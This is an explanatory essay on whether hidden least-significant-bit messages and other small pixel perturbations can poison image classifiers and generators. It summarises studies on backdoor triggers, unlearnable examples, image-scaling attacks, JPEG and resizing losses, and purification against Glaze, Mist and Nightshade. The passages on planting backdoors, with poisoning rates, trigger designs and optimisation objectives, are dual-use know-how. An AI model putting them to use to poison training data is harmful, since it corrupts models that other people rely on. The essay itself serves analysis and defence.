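### Why a hidden sentence teaches nothing

Suppose a website owner hides the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" in the lowest bits of all her photographs. A program written for her scheme can recover the sentence exactly if the file arrives with every value intact. A training program doesn't do this. If a developer trains a language model on web text, the program that extracts the text leaves out the photographs. If the developer trains an image model, each photograph enters the network as a long list of numbers, typically scaled so that 182 and 183 become 0.714 and 0.718. The network multiplies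 these numbers by its weights and adds up the results. No step separates the last bit of each number from the other seven, groups those last bits into eights or looks up the letters they encode.

A large enough network could in principle learn to do all this, but training would not lead it to. To isolate the last bit, it would need a function that flips between 0 and 1 each time the pixel value rises by one, from 0 to 255. It would also need the character code and some way to connect the letters with what it has learned about cities. Training adjusts weights only to reduce the error in predicting the model's target, which is a label for a classifier and a picture for an image generator. Decoding the sentence about Sydney would not help predict either.

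Networks can learn from the lowest bits when the training target depends on them. Li and colleagues note that networks are good at detecting hidden messages when trained on pictures labelled as having a message or not. Such a detector indicates that a picture probably contains a message but doesn't recover the text.

A different kind of experiment suggests that networks learn the lowest bits last. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lossless Implicit Neural Representation via Bit Plane Decomposition*, studied small networks that learn to reproduce one image by predicting the colour at each position. In every design they tested, the networks learned the most significant bits faster than the least significant ones. After 1,000 training steps on standard 8-bit test photographs, six existing designs still had between 4% and 37% of all bits wrong. When the researchers had the network predict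 each bit separately as a 0 or a 1, it reproduced every bit after about 790 steps. Memorising a single picture is very different from learning to recognise or draw dogs, but even networks trained only to copy a picture were slow to learn its lowest bits unless they predicted each bit separately.

### Why a message is weaker than an optimised change of the same size

A perturbation can change the same number of values by the same amount as a hidden message and have a far greater effect on a network. The reason is easiest to see in a single unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

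s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Many image networks take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which have n = 150,528 values. For simplicity, suppose the unit receives all of them and every weight is +1 or −1.

A random message leaves half the values unchanged. It raises some of the others by 1 and lowers the rest by 1, with no relation to the weights, so the effects on s mostly cancel. The net change in s is typically about √(n/2), or 274.

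An attacker who knows the weights can flip a last bit only where doing so raises s. She changes 0 to 1 where the weight is +1, and 1 to 0 where the weight is −1. About half the values qualify, so she changes as many values as the message did, the mean squared error is still 0.5, and the picture looks just as untouched. But each change now raises s by 1, for a total of n/2, or 75,264, which is 274 times the effect of the message.

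In real networks, the weights differ in size, and a unit in the first layer often receives only a small patch of the picture. For a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, n is 147 and the advantage falls to a factor of about 9. An optimised perturbation recovers some of this loss by shifting many units at once, so that their effects add up in later layers. The figure of 274 therefore illustrates the principle and isn't a measurement of any real model.

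Cancellation also occurs across pictures. If each photograph carries a different message, the small adjustments that the messages cause during training have no common direction. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, ran an experiment that supports this, using changes of up to 8 out of 255. They worked with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as birds and ships. When they added different random noise to every training picture, the classifier learned about as well as usual. When they added the same random noise to every picture in a class, it learned to recognise the noise instead of the birds and ships, and its accuracy on clean pictures collapsed. (A developer could avoid most of the damage by stopping the training early, at around the 15th pass through the data.)

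The second result is relevant to hiding the same sentence in every picture of a dog. Identical bits in the same positions form a pattern, and a network might learn to associate that pattern with the label "dog". Repeating the same string of random characters would probably work just as well.

### How small are the changes that researchers test?

Research papers often call a perturbation imperceptible when no pixel value changes by more than a set limit, most commonly 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Adding 8 to 182 (10110110) gives 190 (10111110), which changes the fourth bit from the right. Even adding 1 can change more than the lowest bit. For example, going from 183 (10110111) to 184 (10111000) changes four bits.

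The next table compares a hidden message with these budgets. I calculated the first four rows as if a perturbation used its full budget on every value, so many real perturbations would be somewhat fainter. The last row comes from an experiment described below.

| Change to the picture | Largest change to a value | Mean squared error | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random message in the LSBs | 1 | 0.5 | 51 dB |
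| Budget of 2/255 | 2 | 4 | 42 dB |
| Budget of 4/255 | 4 | 16 | 36 dB |
| Budget of 8/255 | 8 | 64 | 30 dB |
| Sample-specific trigger on ImageNet | 83 | about 124 | 27 dB |

Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies to support the claim that people can't see changes within 8/255. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) disputes this and uses a budget of 4/255, because changes at 8/255 were noticeable in its sample images. So when a paper reports success with "invisible" changes, those changes are usually much larger than the lowest bit can hold.

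### Backdoors in the lowest bits

Li and colleagues showed that a network can learn a pattern stored close to the lowest bits if it consistently appears with a label. They hid the word "Apple", repeated 100 times, in pictures from one class and relabelled those pictures as another class. They then continued training an existing classifier on a mixture of these and clean pictures. This planted a backdoor triggered by the hidden text. In the test on German traffic signs, the classifier misclassified 93% of stop signs containing the hidden text as speed-limit signs.

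The network connected an arbitrary arrangement of bits with the label the researchers had attached to it, and the result has nothing to do with apples. To check that the bits were responsible, the researchers also trained classifiers on pictures that had the wrong labels but no hidden text. For the three pairs of signs they tested, the success rate was between 0% and 2%, compared with 93% to 99% when the training pictures contained the text.

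The attack needed few pictures in some cases. In CIFAR-10, poisoning 4% of one class's 5,000 training pictures, or about 200 of the 50,000 in the full training set, was enough for a success rate of 96.6%. A similar rate in the traffic-sign data required poisoning 22% of a class. The group also tried all 90 pairings of the ten digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals, and the lowest success rate was 68%.

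However, the text did not quite fit in the lowest bits, because 500 characters take 4,000 bits and a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 values. The program fills the lowest bit of every value, then overwrites the second-lowest bit of 928 of them. A greyscale MNIST digit has only 784 values at its original size, so the same text would need more than five bits of each value.

Shorter triggers were much harder for the classifier to learn. A 200-character text takes 1,600 bits, about half the LSBs in a CIFAR-10 image, and the classifier needed 300 passes through the training data to learn it. A 600-character text fills all the LSBs and more than half of the second-lowest bits, and the classifier learned it in 11 passes. The backdoor was therefore least practical when it stayed entirely in the LSBs.

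A regular pattern on a plain background is far easier to learn. Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, added 1 to the value of evenly spaced pixels in MNIST pictures of the digit 0 and labelled them as 2. Ten such pictures in a training set of 55,000 gave the attack a success rate of nearly 100%. Most of an MNIST picture is uniform background, so even a change of 1 stands out as a regular grid. The texture and noise in a photograph would hide the grid.

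The same group also tested traffic signs, using changes of up to 10. The fixed grid did much worse than a pattern computed using a similar classifier. When the attacker had no access to the training pictures and added 10,000 poisoned ones, about 5% as many as the clean pictures, the grid succeeded 51% of the time and the computed pattern 92%. With 4,000 poisoned pictures, the rates were 22% and 88%. Both patterns had the same maximum change, so the gap is consistent with the cancellation argument, but the computed pattern also altered more pixels, which may also have contributed.

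Another well-known attack hides a different pattern in each picture, so a defender has no fixed pattern to find. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues trained one network to write a short string into a picture, with changes adapted to that picture, and another to read it back. They tested the attack on 100,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on 38,000 pictures of 100 celebrities. In each test they poisoned 10% of the training data and relabelled the poisoned pictures as a single class. The attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on ImageNet and 100% of the time on the celebrity pictures. Poisoning only 2% of the data still gave a success rate over 95%.

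The method resembles steganography, but it changes much more than the lowest bits. The largest change to a pixel value was about 83 in the ImageNet pictures and 91 in the faces. The reported signal-to-noise ratio implies a mean squared error for ImageNet roughly 250 times that of a random message in the lowest bits. The pictures looked natural to the researchers, but this experiment can't show that networks learn from changes to the lowest bits alone.

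All three backdoor attacks relied on wrong labels. An illustrator can mislabel her picture by writing a false caption, but a filter that compares pictures with captions will often catch this "dirty-label" poison.

### Why ordinary users would notice nothing

A backdoor tied to the lowest bits works only when someone submits a picture with the right bits. An ordinary photograph contains no hidden text, and only about half of its lowest bits would match any given message by chance, so the poisoned classifier treats it normally. In one of the MNIST tests, accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.5% to 99.0% after poisoning. The sample-specific triggers also reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

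This method suits an attacker who wants to get past a face-recognition system and can choose the picture it receives. Like other backdoors, it is little use to an artist who wants to spoil an image generator for ordinary customers. Customers mostly type words, which contain no pixels to carry the pattern, and those who upload a photograph for editing would trigger the backdoor only if they had first hidden the pattern in it.

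### Unlearnable examples

Huang and colleagues developed a method that needs no trigger and leaves the labels correct. They add a perturbation that lowers the model's error on a picture, and call the result an unlearnable example. When the error is almost zero, training barely adjusts the weights, so the model learns very little from the picture.

To find the perturbation, the program solves a problem with two minimisations:

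minimise over θ: the average of [ minimise over δ: L(f(x + δ), y) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, f a classifier with weights θ, and L the classifier's error. The program trains the classifier for a few steps, then adjusts each perturbation δ to reduce the error further, and repeats this until the error is close to zero. The limit ε on each perturbation is 8/255. The person protecting the pictures doesn't change any labels, but she has to know or guess the labels the developer will use.

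Huang and colleagues altered every picture in the CIFAR-10 training set, and a common type of classifier trained on the altered pictures got 20% of clean test pictures right, down from 95%. Random guessing would get 10%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 71% to 15%, and on 100 classes from ImageNet it fell from 60% to 12%. The perturbations also worked on three other types of classifier that the researchers had not used to compute them. Applying the same perturbation to every picture in a class was usually even more effective.

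The effect almost disappeared when some of the training pictures were clean:

| Share of CIFAR-10 training pictures altered | Accuracy after training on all pictures | Accuracy after training on the clean pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | |

With 80% of the pictures altered, the classifier reached 87% accuracy, slightly more than with the clean 20% alone. The altered pictures added little but did not damage what the classifier learned from the others. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports the same pattern for a newer method. For a creator, making pictures unlearnable is therefore closer to withdrawing them from the dataset than to poisoning it.

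Someone who controls every picture of a subject can do more. When the researchers altered only the bird pictures in CIFAR-10, the classifier failed to recognise birds but handled the other nine classes normally. In a test with faces, they altered all the training pictures of 50 of the more than 10,000 people in a collection. The trained model recognised those 50 people in clean photographs 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. It could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same one of those people, because it had learned how faces differ from the pictures of the thousands of others. An illustrator with an invented character that nobody else draws might be in a similar position, but an illustrator who draws dogs is not. All of these tests used classifiers, so they don't show what would happen in an image generator.

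Later work found several ways around the protection. One is adversarial training, in which the developer alters each training picture to raise the model's error, so that the model can't rely on faint patterns. Huang and colleagues found that this restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) therefore proposed perturbations designed to withstand adversarial training. According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), those perturbations and another robust kind fail once the developer's alterations are more than half as large as the protective ones. If the same ratio held for the smallest changes, which none of these studies tested, a developer could defeat a protective change of 1 by altering values by slightly more than 0.5.

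Another way around the protection is to filter out fine detail before training. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that this severely weakens earlier unlearnable examples, because their perturbations depend mostly on fine detail. The paper's own method spreads the perturbation over both coarse and fine detail, and it kept working after such filtering. However, it allowed changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value, eight times the largest change possible in the lowest bit. The researchers also altered the whole training set, which a person publishing on the web can't do.

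## Would changes in the lowest bits survive the journey into a training set?

Changes in the lowest bits rarely survive, because most of the programs that handle a picture between the web page and the training run calculate new pixel values. They shrink and compress pictures to save storage and bandwidth, and overwrite the lowest bits as a side effect. Li and colleagues taught a classifier to respond to the hidden word "Apple", but they avoided this problem by training it directly on the files they had altered.

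The website owner who hides the sentence about Sydney in a 1024 by 1024 pixel photograph has to save the file in a lossless format such as PNG, which keeps every value exactly. JPEG has been the most popular way to compress pictures since the early 1990s, according to *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (2020), but it saves space by storing approximate values. If she saves the altered photograph as a JPEG, she destroys the message before anyone downloads the file.

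### From the web page to the dataset

Many hosting services show visitors copies of uploaded pictures rather than the original files. One is Spectrum, a service for shops that sell customised products. Its *Image Encoding* page gives a default JPEG quality of 90 on a scale of 0 to 100, but the service keeps a picture's original format unless the shop asks for another. A PNG might therefore pass through Spectrum intact, but a site that converts everything to JPEG would alter it.

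The developer then downloads the picture, often with img2dataset, a free program that turns a list of image addresses into a dataset. Its page on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, includes example commands for LAION-5B and two other very large collections, COYO-700M and CommonPool. By default, the program fits each picture into a 256-by-256-pixel square, fills any remaining space with white and saves the result as a JPEG at quality 95. A million pictures of that size take 29.9 gigabytes as JPEGs, compared with 98 to 188 gigabytes as PNGs, so few developers would choose PNG for billions of pictures.

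According to the same page, users can compare each download with a fingerprint of the file that LAION originally found, but some good pictures fail this check because websites have slightly changed them.

### What JPEG does to the last bit

JPEG first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. It then divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block with 64 numbers called coefficients. The first coefficient gives the block's overall brightness, and the others give the strengths of wave-like patterns that range from gentle shading to very fine detail. Finally, it rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a set step size. *Shield* (2018), which tests JPEG as a defence against evasion attacks, explains that this rounding saves most of the space and suppresses fine detail more than anything else, because people notice fine detail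 least.

The steps come from a table, and a quality setting scales them. In the standard table for brightness, they range from 1 to 12 at quality 95 and from 5 to 61 at quality 75.

A random message in the last bits of a greyscale picture shifts each coefficient by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.7. (In a colour picture, the changes to red, green and blue partly cancel, and the figure for brightness is about 0.5.) Suppose a coefficient is 37.2 and the step is 8. JPEG stores it as 40, the nearest multiple of 8. If the message shifts it to 37.9, JPEG still stores 40. The message makes a difference only when the coefficient was already close to a midpoint between two multiples, such as 36. If coefficients are equally likely to fall anywhere between multiples, the share that changes is roughly the average size of the shift, 0.56, divided by the step:

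| Step | Where it occurs in the standard brightness table | Coefficients that the message changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smallest step at quality 95 | 51% |
| 5 | Smallest step at quality 75 | 11% |
| 8 | Overall brightness at quality 75 | 7% |
| 12 | Largest step at quality 95 | 5% |
| 61 | Largest step at quality 75 | 1% |

(For a step of 1, the simple division overstates the share, so the table gives the exact calculation.)

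Even fewer would change in real photographs, because most coefficients for fine detail are close to zero. With a step of 8, a coefficient has to reach 4 in either direction before it rounds to anything other than zero, and a shift of 0.7 almost never moves it that far. Even at quality 95, 43 of the 64 steps are 4 or larger.

JPEG's own errors also destroy the message. *CAS-CNN* (2016), a study of repairing compressed pictures, measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 36.9 dB for standard test photographs at quality 80, which corresponds to a mean squared error of about 13, or 27 times that of the hidden message. For the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10, *Classifying degraded images over various levels of degradation* (2020) reports 33.7 dB at quality 90, a mean squared error of about 28. After errors of this size, the last bit of a pixel value matches the one the owner wrote about half the time, as it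 would by chance, so a program that tries to read the message gets gibberish.

But JPEG may not remove every trace of the change. Suppose the owner shifts the same coefficient by 0.7 in thousands of photographs. With a step of 8, about 9% of those coefficients cross a midpoint, and the ones that cross move by a full 8, so the average shift is still 0.7. This holds only where coefficients vary widely compared with the step, as they do for coarse shading. Where they cluster near zero, they round to zero with or without the shift, and the trace disappears.

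An early experiment on evasion is consistent with this. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) used changes of size 1, computed to fool a trained classifier. JPEG compression restored much of the classifier's accuracy, but not all of it. A change as small as an LSB flip can therefore keep some of its effect after JPEG compression if someone computes it to mislead a particular network. With changes of size 5 or 10, JPEG no longer restored enough accuracy to be a practical defence.

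### Resizing and cropping

img2dataset shrinks a picture before it saves the JPEG. Its default method, called area scaling, averages all the original pixels that fall within each new one. When the owner's photograph goes from 1024 to 256 pixels a side, each new value is the average of 16 old ones. Sixteen random changes mostly cancel, so the standard deviation falls from 0.7 to about 0.18. The program then rounds the average to a whole number, and only about 14% of the new values differ from those it would have calculated from the unaltered photograph. No program could recover 16 separate bits from one such value.

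Averaging doesn't weaken changes that all go in the same direction. The owner could set every last bit in a large square to 1, which raises the even values by 1, leaves the odd ones alone and makes the square about 0.5 brighter on average. Setting the last bits in the neighbouring squares to 0 would create a chequerboard with a contrast of 1 out of 255. By the arithmetic above, much of it would survive resizing and JPEG. But it would contain far less information than an ordinary LSB message, and the photograph's own variations in brightness would be much larger than the pattern's.

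Cropping a picture leaves the remaining bits unchanged, but it removes part of the message and shifts the rest, so a program that reads the bits in order would start in the wrong place. Many training programs randomly crop or mirror pictures each time they use them, so a fixed pattern would keep appearing in different positions.

### The encoder of an image generator

Stable Diffusion and similar generators then compress the picture again with their own feature extractor. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the extractor turns a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which has 786,432 values, into a grid of 16,384 numbers. A message hidden in the last bit of every value would be 786,432 bits long, and the grid, at 16 bits per number, could hold only a third of it even if it stored nothing else. In practice, the grid has to describe the picture. The extractor is trained to reduce visible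 errors when the picture is reconstructed, and random last bits have almost no effect on those errors.

The extractor does respond to small changes computed for it, which is how Nightshade works. A computed change confined to the last bit would presumably shift the grid a little too. Nobody appears to have measured how much of that shift would survive resizing and JPEG compression.

### Tests with stronger changes

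No published experiment appears to follow an LSB trigger through this whole sequence, but several have tested stronger changes against parts of it.

Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, planted backdoor triggers in small pictures, compressed all the training pictures, poisoned and clean, and trained classifiers on the results. The three attacks compared here all work well on uncompressed pictures. BppAttack, the closest to low-bit poisoning, rounds colours to fewer levels and so rewrites the low-order bits. After compression, it succeeded 44% of the time on CIFAR-10 with one type of classifier and 13% with another. FTrojan, which adds a faint pattern to chosen frequencies, succeeded 13% and 11% of the time. WaNet, which bends the picture slightly, was the least affected with the first classifier, at 78%, but fell to 17% with the second. These figures are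 for a compressor based on a neural network. The older JPEG 2000 format gave similar results with the first classifier.

Two clean-label attacks, which keep the correct labels, also did badly, succeeding only 10% and 17% of the time on compressed pictures of traffic signs.

In the same study, the researchers designed a trigger that compression creates instead of destroying. The attacker compresses the poisoned pictures with settings that keep more detail in some squares than in others, which leaves a faint chequerboard of sharper and softer areas. This trigger succeeded over 99% of the time in the main tests. When the researchers compressed the traffic signs again as ordinary JPEGs, a coarse version of the trigger still succeeded 96% of the time at quality 75 and 80% at quality 50. But the mean squared error of such pictures was about 12, roughly 24 times that of an LSB message, so the result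 doesn't show that low bits can survive.

Noise-like triggers also fail when a camera captures them. In *Invisible Poison*, Ning, Li and colleagues mixed a noise pattern into 1% of the training pictures. An exact digital copy of the pattern then set off the backdoor 97% of the time, but a photograph of the trigger picture displayed on a monitor did so less than 9% of the time. This test degraded only the trigger picture, not the training data.

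Unlearnable examples survive compression better. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested 12 ways of making them against simple compression, including JPEG, conversion to greyscale and reducing the number of colour levels. This restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 82% on average, compared with about 95% for a classifier trained on clean pictures. However, the paper used JPEG at quality 10, where the smallest brightness step is 50, and milder compression restored less accuracy. A downloader that saves at quality 95 would therefore leave much of this protection in place. The perturbations typically change pixel values by up to 8 out of 255, so their survival is little evidence that changes of 1 would survive.

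### When low bits do get through

The lowest bits reach a model unchanged if every program that handles the file keeps the exact values. The owner would have to publish a PNG on a site that doesn't convert it. The developer would have to keep the original file and train on the picture uncropped and at its original size.

img2dataset has settings for this. One turns off all resizing and conversion, though its documentation recommends this only to people with plenty of storage who plan to process the pictures with another program. A second setting skips re-encoding for pictures that the program doesn't resize. Merely raising the JPEG quality to 100 isn't enough, because JPEG still rounds at that setting.

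Later programs may overwrite the bits anyway. *Working with images*, a guide to FFCV, a library that speeds up the loading of training data, includes an example that shrinks large pictures to 256 pixels and stores some of them as JPEGs at quality 50. Low bits are most likely to survive in small projects, such as when a hobbyist trains a classifier on PNGs that are already the right size, or a laboratory works with uncompressed medical scans.

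### Sound

The same obstacles apply to the lowest bits of a recording. MP3, AAC and Opus all convert short stretches of sound into frequencies and round the strength of each, most coarsely where louder sounds nearby would hide the error. In ordinary music, a message in the lowest bits is usually much smaller than this rounding. A CD-quality stereo recording has 88,200 lowest bits per second, while an MP3 at a common setting has only 128,000 bits per second for everything. Preserving a random message that filled all the lowest bits would take up more than two-thirds of the file.

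Developers also often resample recordings, for example from 44,100 samples per second to 16,000 for speech. Each new sample is a weighted mixture of several old ones, so its last bit doesn't correspond to any bit in the original. Even saving a CD-quality file as Opus involves resampling it, because Opus runs internally at fixed rates of up to 48,000 samples per second, and 44,100 isn't one of them.

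Many audio models then receive a spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy at each pitch and moment. A typical speech system describes each window of 400 samples with 80 numbers, each of which combines the energy of neighbouring frequencies. A message in the last bits adds faint noise to those numbers, and the noise might be measurable only in otherwise completely silent passages. Lossless formats such as WAV and FLAC keep the last bits until a program resamples the recording or makes a spectrogram.

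### When resizing helps the attacker

Resizing can also reveal a hidden picture. *Seeing is not believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) showed how to make images whose content changes dramatically when a program shrinks them. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) illustrates this with a photograph of a sheep that turns into a wolf. A person who checks the full-size file and its caption finds nothing wrong, but the model trains on a wolf labelled as a sheep.

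The attack works because some scaling methods ignore most of the original pixels. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one original pixel for each new one. If it reduces a picture from 1024 to 256 pixels a side, it uses one pixel in 16. An attacker can write the wolf into those pixels and leave the rest unchanged. From a normal viewing distance, the changed pixels look like slight noise on the sheep.

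To find the least visible version, the attacker solves this problem:

minimise over Δ: ‖Δ‖², subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel

S is the picture of the sheep, T is the small picture of the wolf, and Δ is the change made to S. The condition is that the altered picture, once scaled down, matches T to within a small tolerance ε. The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the final size, but nothing about the model.

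Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used the method to hide poison. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 256 by 256 pixels, added a black square that appeared only after a program shrank them to 32 by 32, and changed their labels to a target class. With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, the backdoor worked almost every time, and hiding the square didn't lower the success rate. They also hid a faint picture of a dog in correctly labelled pictures of cats, so that the classifier would mistake that dog for a cat. Two existing detectors shrink a picture, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. Both missed the hidden squares because the squares covered too little of the picture.

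A developer can prevent the attack by choosing a scaling method that gives weight to every pixel. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) traced the weakness to methods that use a small, fixed neighbourhood of pixels however much they shrink the picture. The usual bilinear method in OpenCV and TensorFlow does this. Area scaling averages the whole block, so an attacker would have to change so many pixels that people would notice. Pillow's bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos methods are also resistant because they widen the neighbourhood as the reduction grows. For vulnerable methods, Quiring and colleagues developed a filter that cleans the pixels the method will use.

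img2dataset's default area scaling defeats the attack, even though an attacker can easily guess that the resized pictures will be 256 pixels wide. If a developer used a weaker scaling method, the filtering and recaptioning that usually follow the download would probably still reject or relabel a wolf captioned "sheep". The attack also has little to do with low-order bits, since it can change the chosen pixels by almost any amount.

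### Is low-bit poisoning feasible?

Under img2dataset's default settings, a message hidden in the lowest bits of an image published on the open web is unreadable by the time the file reaches the dataset. Different settings might preserve it, but the person who published the image can't choose them, and most image generators would still compress the picture again before training on it.

Even if the file arrived intact, ordinary training wouldn't decode the message. *The Helmholtz Method* (2018), a study of how compression affects machine learning, goes too far as a general rule in concluding that the lower bits of a picture contain only noise, since models have learned backdoors from those bits in the laboratory. But those backdoors depended on false labels and on exact copies of the altered pictures.

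A faint, repeated pattern computed for a particular feature extractor is more likely to reach a training set than a hidden message, because part of it could survive resizing and JPEG compression. No one has tested whether it would change what an image generator learns. Nightshade makes much larger changes, and its developers expect them to survive compression. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* tells artists to resize a picture before running the program, but allows them to convert the finished picture to JPEG.

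## Can a trainer remove stronger changes to pictures?

A trainer can remove much of the effect of stronger changes in most cases researchers have tested, although few of those tests involved Nightshade. Nightshade and Glaze make changes that their developers expect to survive ordinary resizing and compression. A trainer who still wants the pictures can use purification, which means processing each file specifically to remove the changes.

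An artist has to choose her changes to a picture before the trainer chooses how to remove them. When Mignon Zakuga posts a picture, she doesn't know who will train on it, with which model or in what year. The trainer has the finished file, can try several ways of cleaning it and can wait for a better one. If a stronger version of Glaze appears, Zakuga can run it on her old pictures and upload them again, but internet archives and earlier downloads still hold copies with the weaker protection. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that no improvement to the tools can remove this disadvantage.

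In research on evasion, by contrast, the attacker has the advantage. A developer cleans incoming pictures with a fixed program, and an attacker who studies the program can compute a perturbation that survives it. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) point out in *BlurGuard* that cleaning methods that were too weak to stop evasion are effective at removing artists' protective changes, because the changes in a published picture stay the same when someone invents a new cleaner.

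### Adding noise, then upscaling

Hönig and colleagues tested three tools that protect artists from imitators. Glaze and Mist mislead the generator's feature extractor. Anti-DreamBooth instead raises the error of the part of the generator that removes noise. Hönig and colleagues did not test Nightshade.

In their most effective cleaning method, the imitator adds a small amount of random noise to the protected picture, then runs it through the Stable Diffusion Upscaler, a public model that enlarges pictures and fills in detail. The upscaler's developers trained it on pictures with added noise, so it removes noise, along with much of the perturbation. Glaze's developers had already tested a similar method, which compressed the picture as a JPEG before upscaling it, and reported that Glaze withstood it. Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnifies the marks JPEG compression leaves,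 so they replaced the compression with noise.

They chose five historical and five contemporary artists and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures by each. Paid online workers compared pictures from this model with pictures from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected work, and chose the one with the better quality or the closer style. Workers would choose pictures from the model trained on protected work 50% of the time if cleaning fully undid the protection, and almost never if the protection held completely.

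After noise and upscaling, the median artist's score was above 40% for each of the three tools. Glaze's developers had objected that an earlier cleaning method worked mainly for famous painters whose style the model had already learned. The averages here answer that objection, at 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary artists.

Glaze lost much of its effect even without cleaning. Workers preferred the imitation made from glazed pictures 30% of the time, whereas the original evaluation of Glaze implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues used a popular fine-tuning program. They attribute the gap to small differences between that program and the one Glaze's developers used, and an artist can't control which program an imitator uses.

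Some protection remained, since 40% is less than 50%, but it varied widely between artists. The best-protected artists were mostly those the model imitated badly even from unprotected work. The workers were not artists. Most of the artists the group approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the tools' weaknesses.

Glaze 2.0, which came out after the main study, failed against these cleaning methods. Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which targets them. The update can help with new pictures, but not with copies of glazed pictures that imitators already have.

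### Purifying with a diffusion model

Image generators learn to turn noise into pictures, and a trainer can use this ability to clean a file. In a method called DiffPure, the trainer partly buries the altered picture in noise:

noisy picture = √a · (x + δ) + √(1 − a) · ε

Here x is the original picture, δ is the artist's perturbation and ε is random noise. The trainer chooses a value of a between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means more noise. A generator then removes the noise step by step, filling in whatever its training makes likely.

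Suppose a is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do inside these models. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.32, or 40 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The perturbation might change each value by 8 or 16 steps, which is much less than the noise, but the outline of a dog is still clear. Some of the perturbation survives if the trainer adds too little noise, while too much makes the generator start to redraw the dog.

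Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, compared purified copies of clean and altered pictures. As they added more noise, the two groups became harder to tell apart. The difference between a clean picture and its altered version was also far smaller than the range of results that purification produced.

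Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, built a purifier called EditorClean from FLUX, a public generator with a different internal design from the models that most protections target. They trained it on about 2,000 ordinary pictures with added random noise, which took four hours on one graphics card. None of these pictures were protected, so using EditorClean doesn't require knowing which tool the artist used.

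Most of their tests involved editing. They protected pictures of celebrities, objects and animals with six tools, including Mist, PhotoGuard, AdvDM and SDS, and ran 2,100 tasks in which Stable Diffusion changed part of a picture. A protection succeeds if it spoils the edit. Cleaning the protected pictures with EditorClean brought their edits closer to those of unprotected pictures, reducing the difference, as measured by FID, by roughly 50% to 70%. The protections therefore disrupted an existing model less after cleaning, but this is only indirect evidence about training because editing doesn't change the model's weights.

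A smaller experiment did involve training. The group fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 19 subjects and measured how often a classifier recognised the right subject in the resulting pictures:

| Pictures used for fine-tuning | Protected with Mist | Protected with PhotoGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Protected, not cleaned | 35% | 24% |
| Cleaned with JPEG | 48% | 43% |
| Cleaned with GrIDPure, a relative of DiffPure | 54% | 55% |
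| Cleaned with EditorClean | 61% | 61% |
| Never protected | 59% | 59% |

By this measure, EditorClean undid all the damage. It also did so in a test of style imitation with three artists, which used textual inversion. This method leaves the generator unchanged and searches for an artificial word that makes it reproduce the sample pictures. For pictures altered with Mist, cleaning raised the share of results in the right style from 0.7% to 99.3%. JPEG compression alone raised it to 90.3%, so this kind of imitation was easy to restore.

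Cleaning changes how a picture looks, because the purifier repaints it. Zhao and colleagues measured the visible difference between cleaned pictures and the originals with LPIPS, the same kind of score Nightshade uses to limit its changes to 0.07. EditorClean's averages ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. If the scores are comparable, a picture altered by Nightshade and then cleaned by EditorClean would look less like the artist's original than the Nightshade version did. A trainer who only needs pictures of dogs to look like dogs could probably accept this, since the repainting doesn't consistently make them look more like cats. It is a bigger problem for an imitator who wants the artist's exact brushwork, which the repainting may alter.

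Zhao and colleagues also gave protected pictures to five newer editing systems, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, without cleaning them first. The edits were about as good as edits of unprotected pictures. The group had computed those perturbations for Stable Diffusion 1.5. When they recomputed three of the protections for one of the newer systems, Step1X-Edit, the protections disrupted its edits, but EditorClean then removed much of the effect. The published examples from the commercial systems are few, but they suggest that a perturbation can lose its effect simply because developers switch to a different model.

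### Learning what a public tool adds

LightShed is the only removal method here whose developers report testing it on Nightshade itself. It relies on the tools being available for anyone to download. A trainer runs Nightshade on clean pictures and compares each result with its original, which gives thousands of examples of what the program adds.

According to Martin and colleagues, LightShed then works as follows:

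1. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds something from the compressed version. This one learns to ignore the dog and rebuild only the perturbation.
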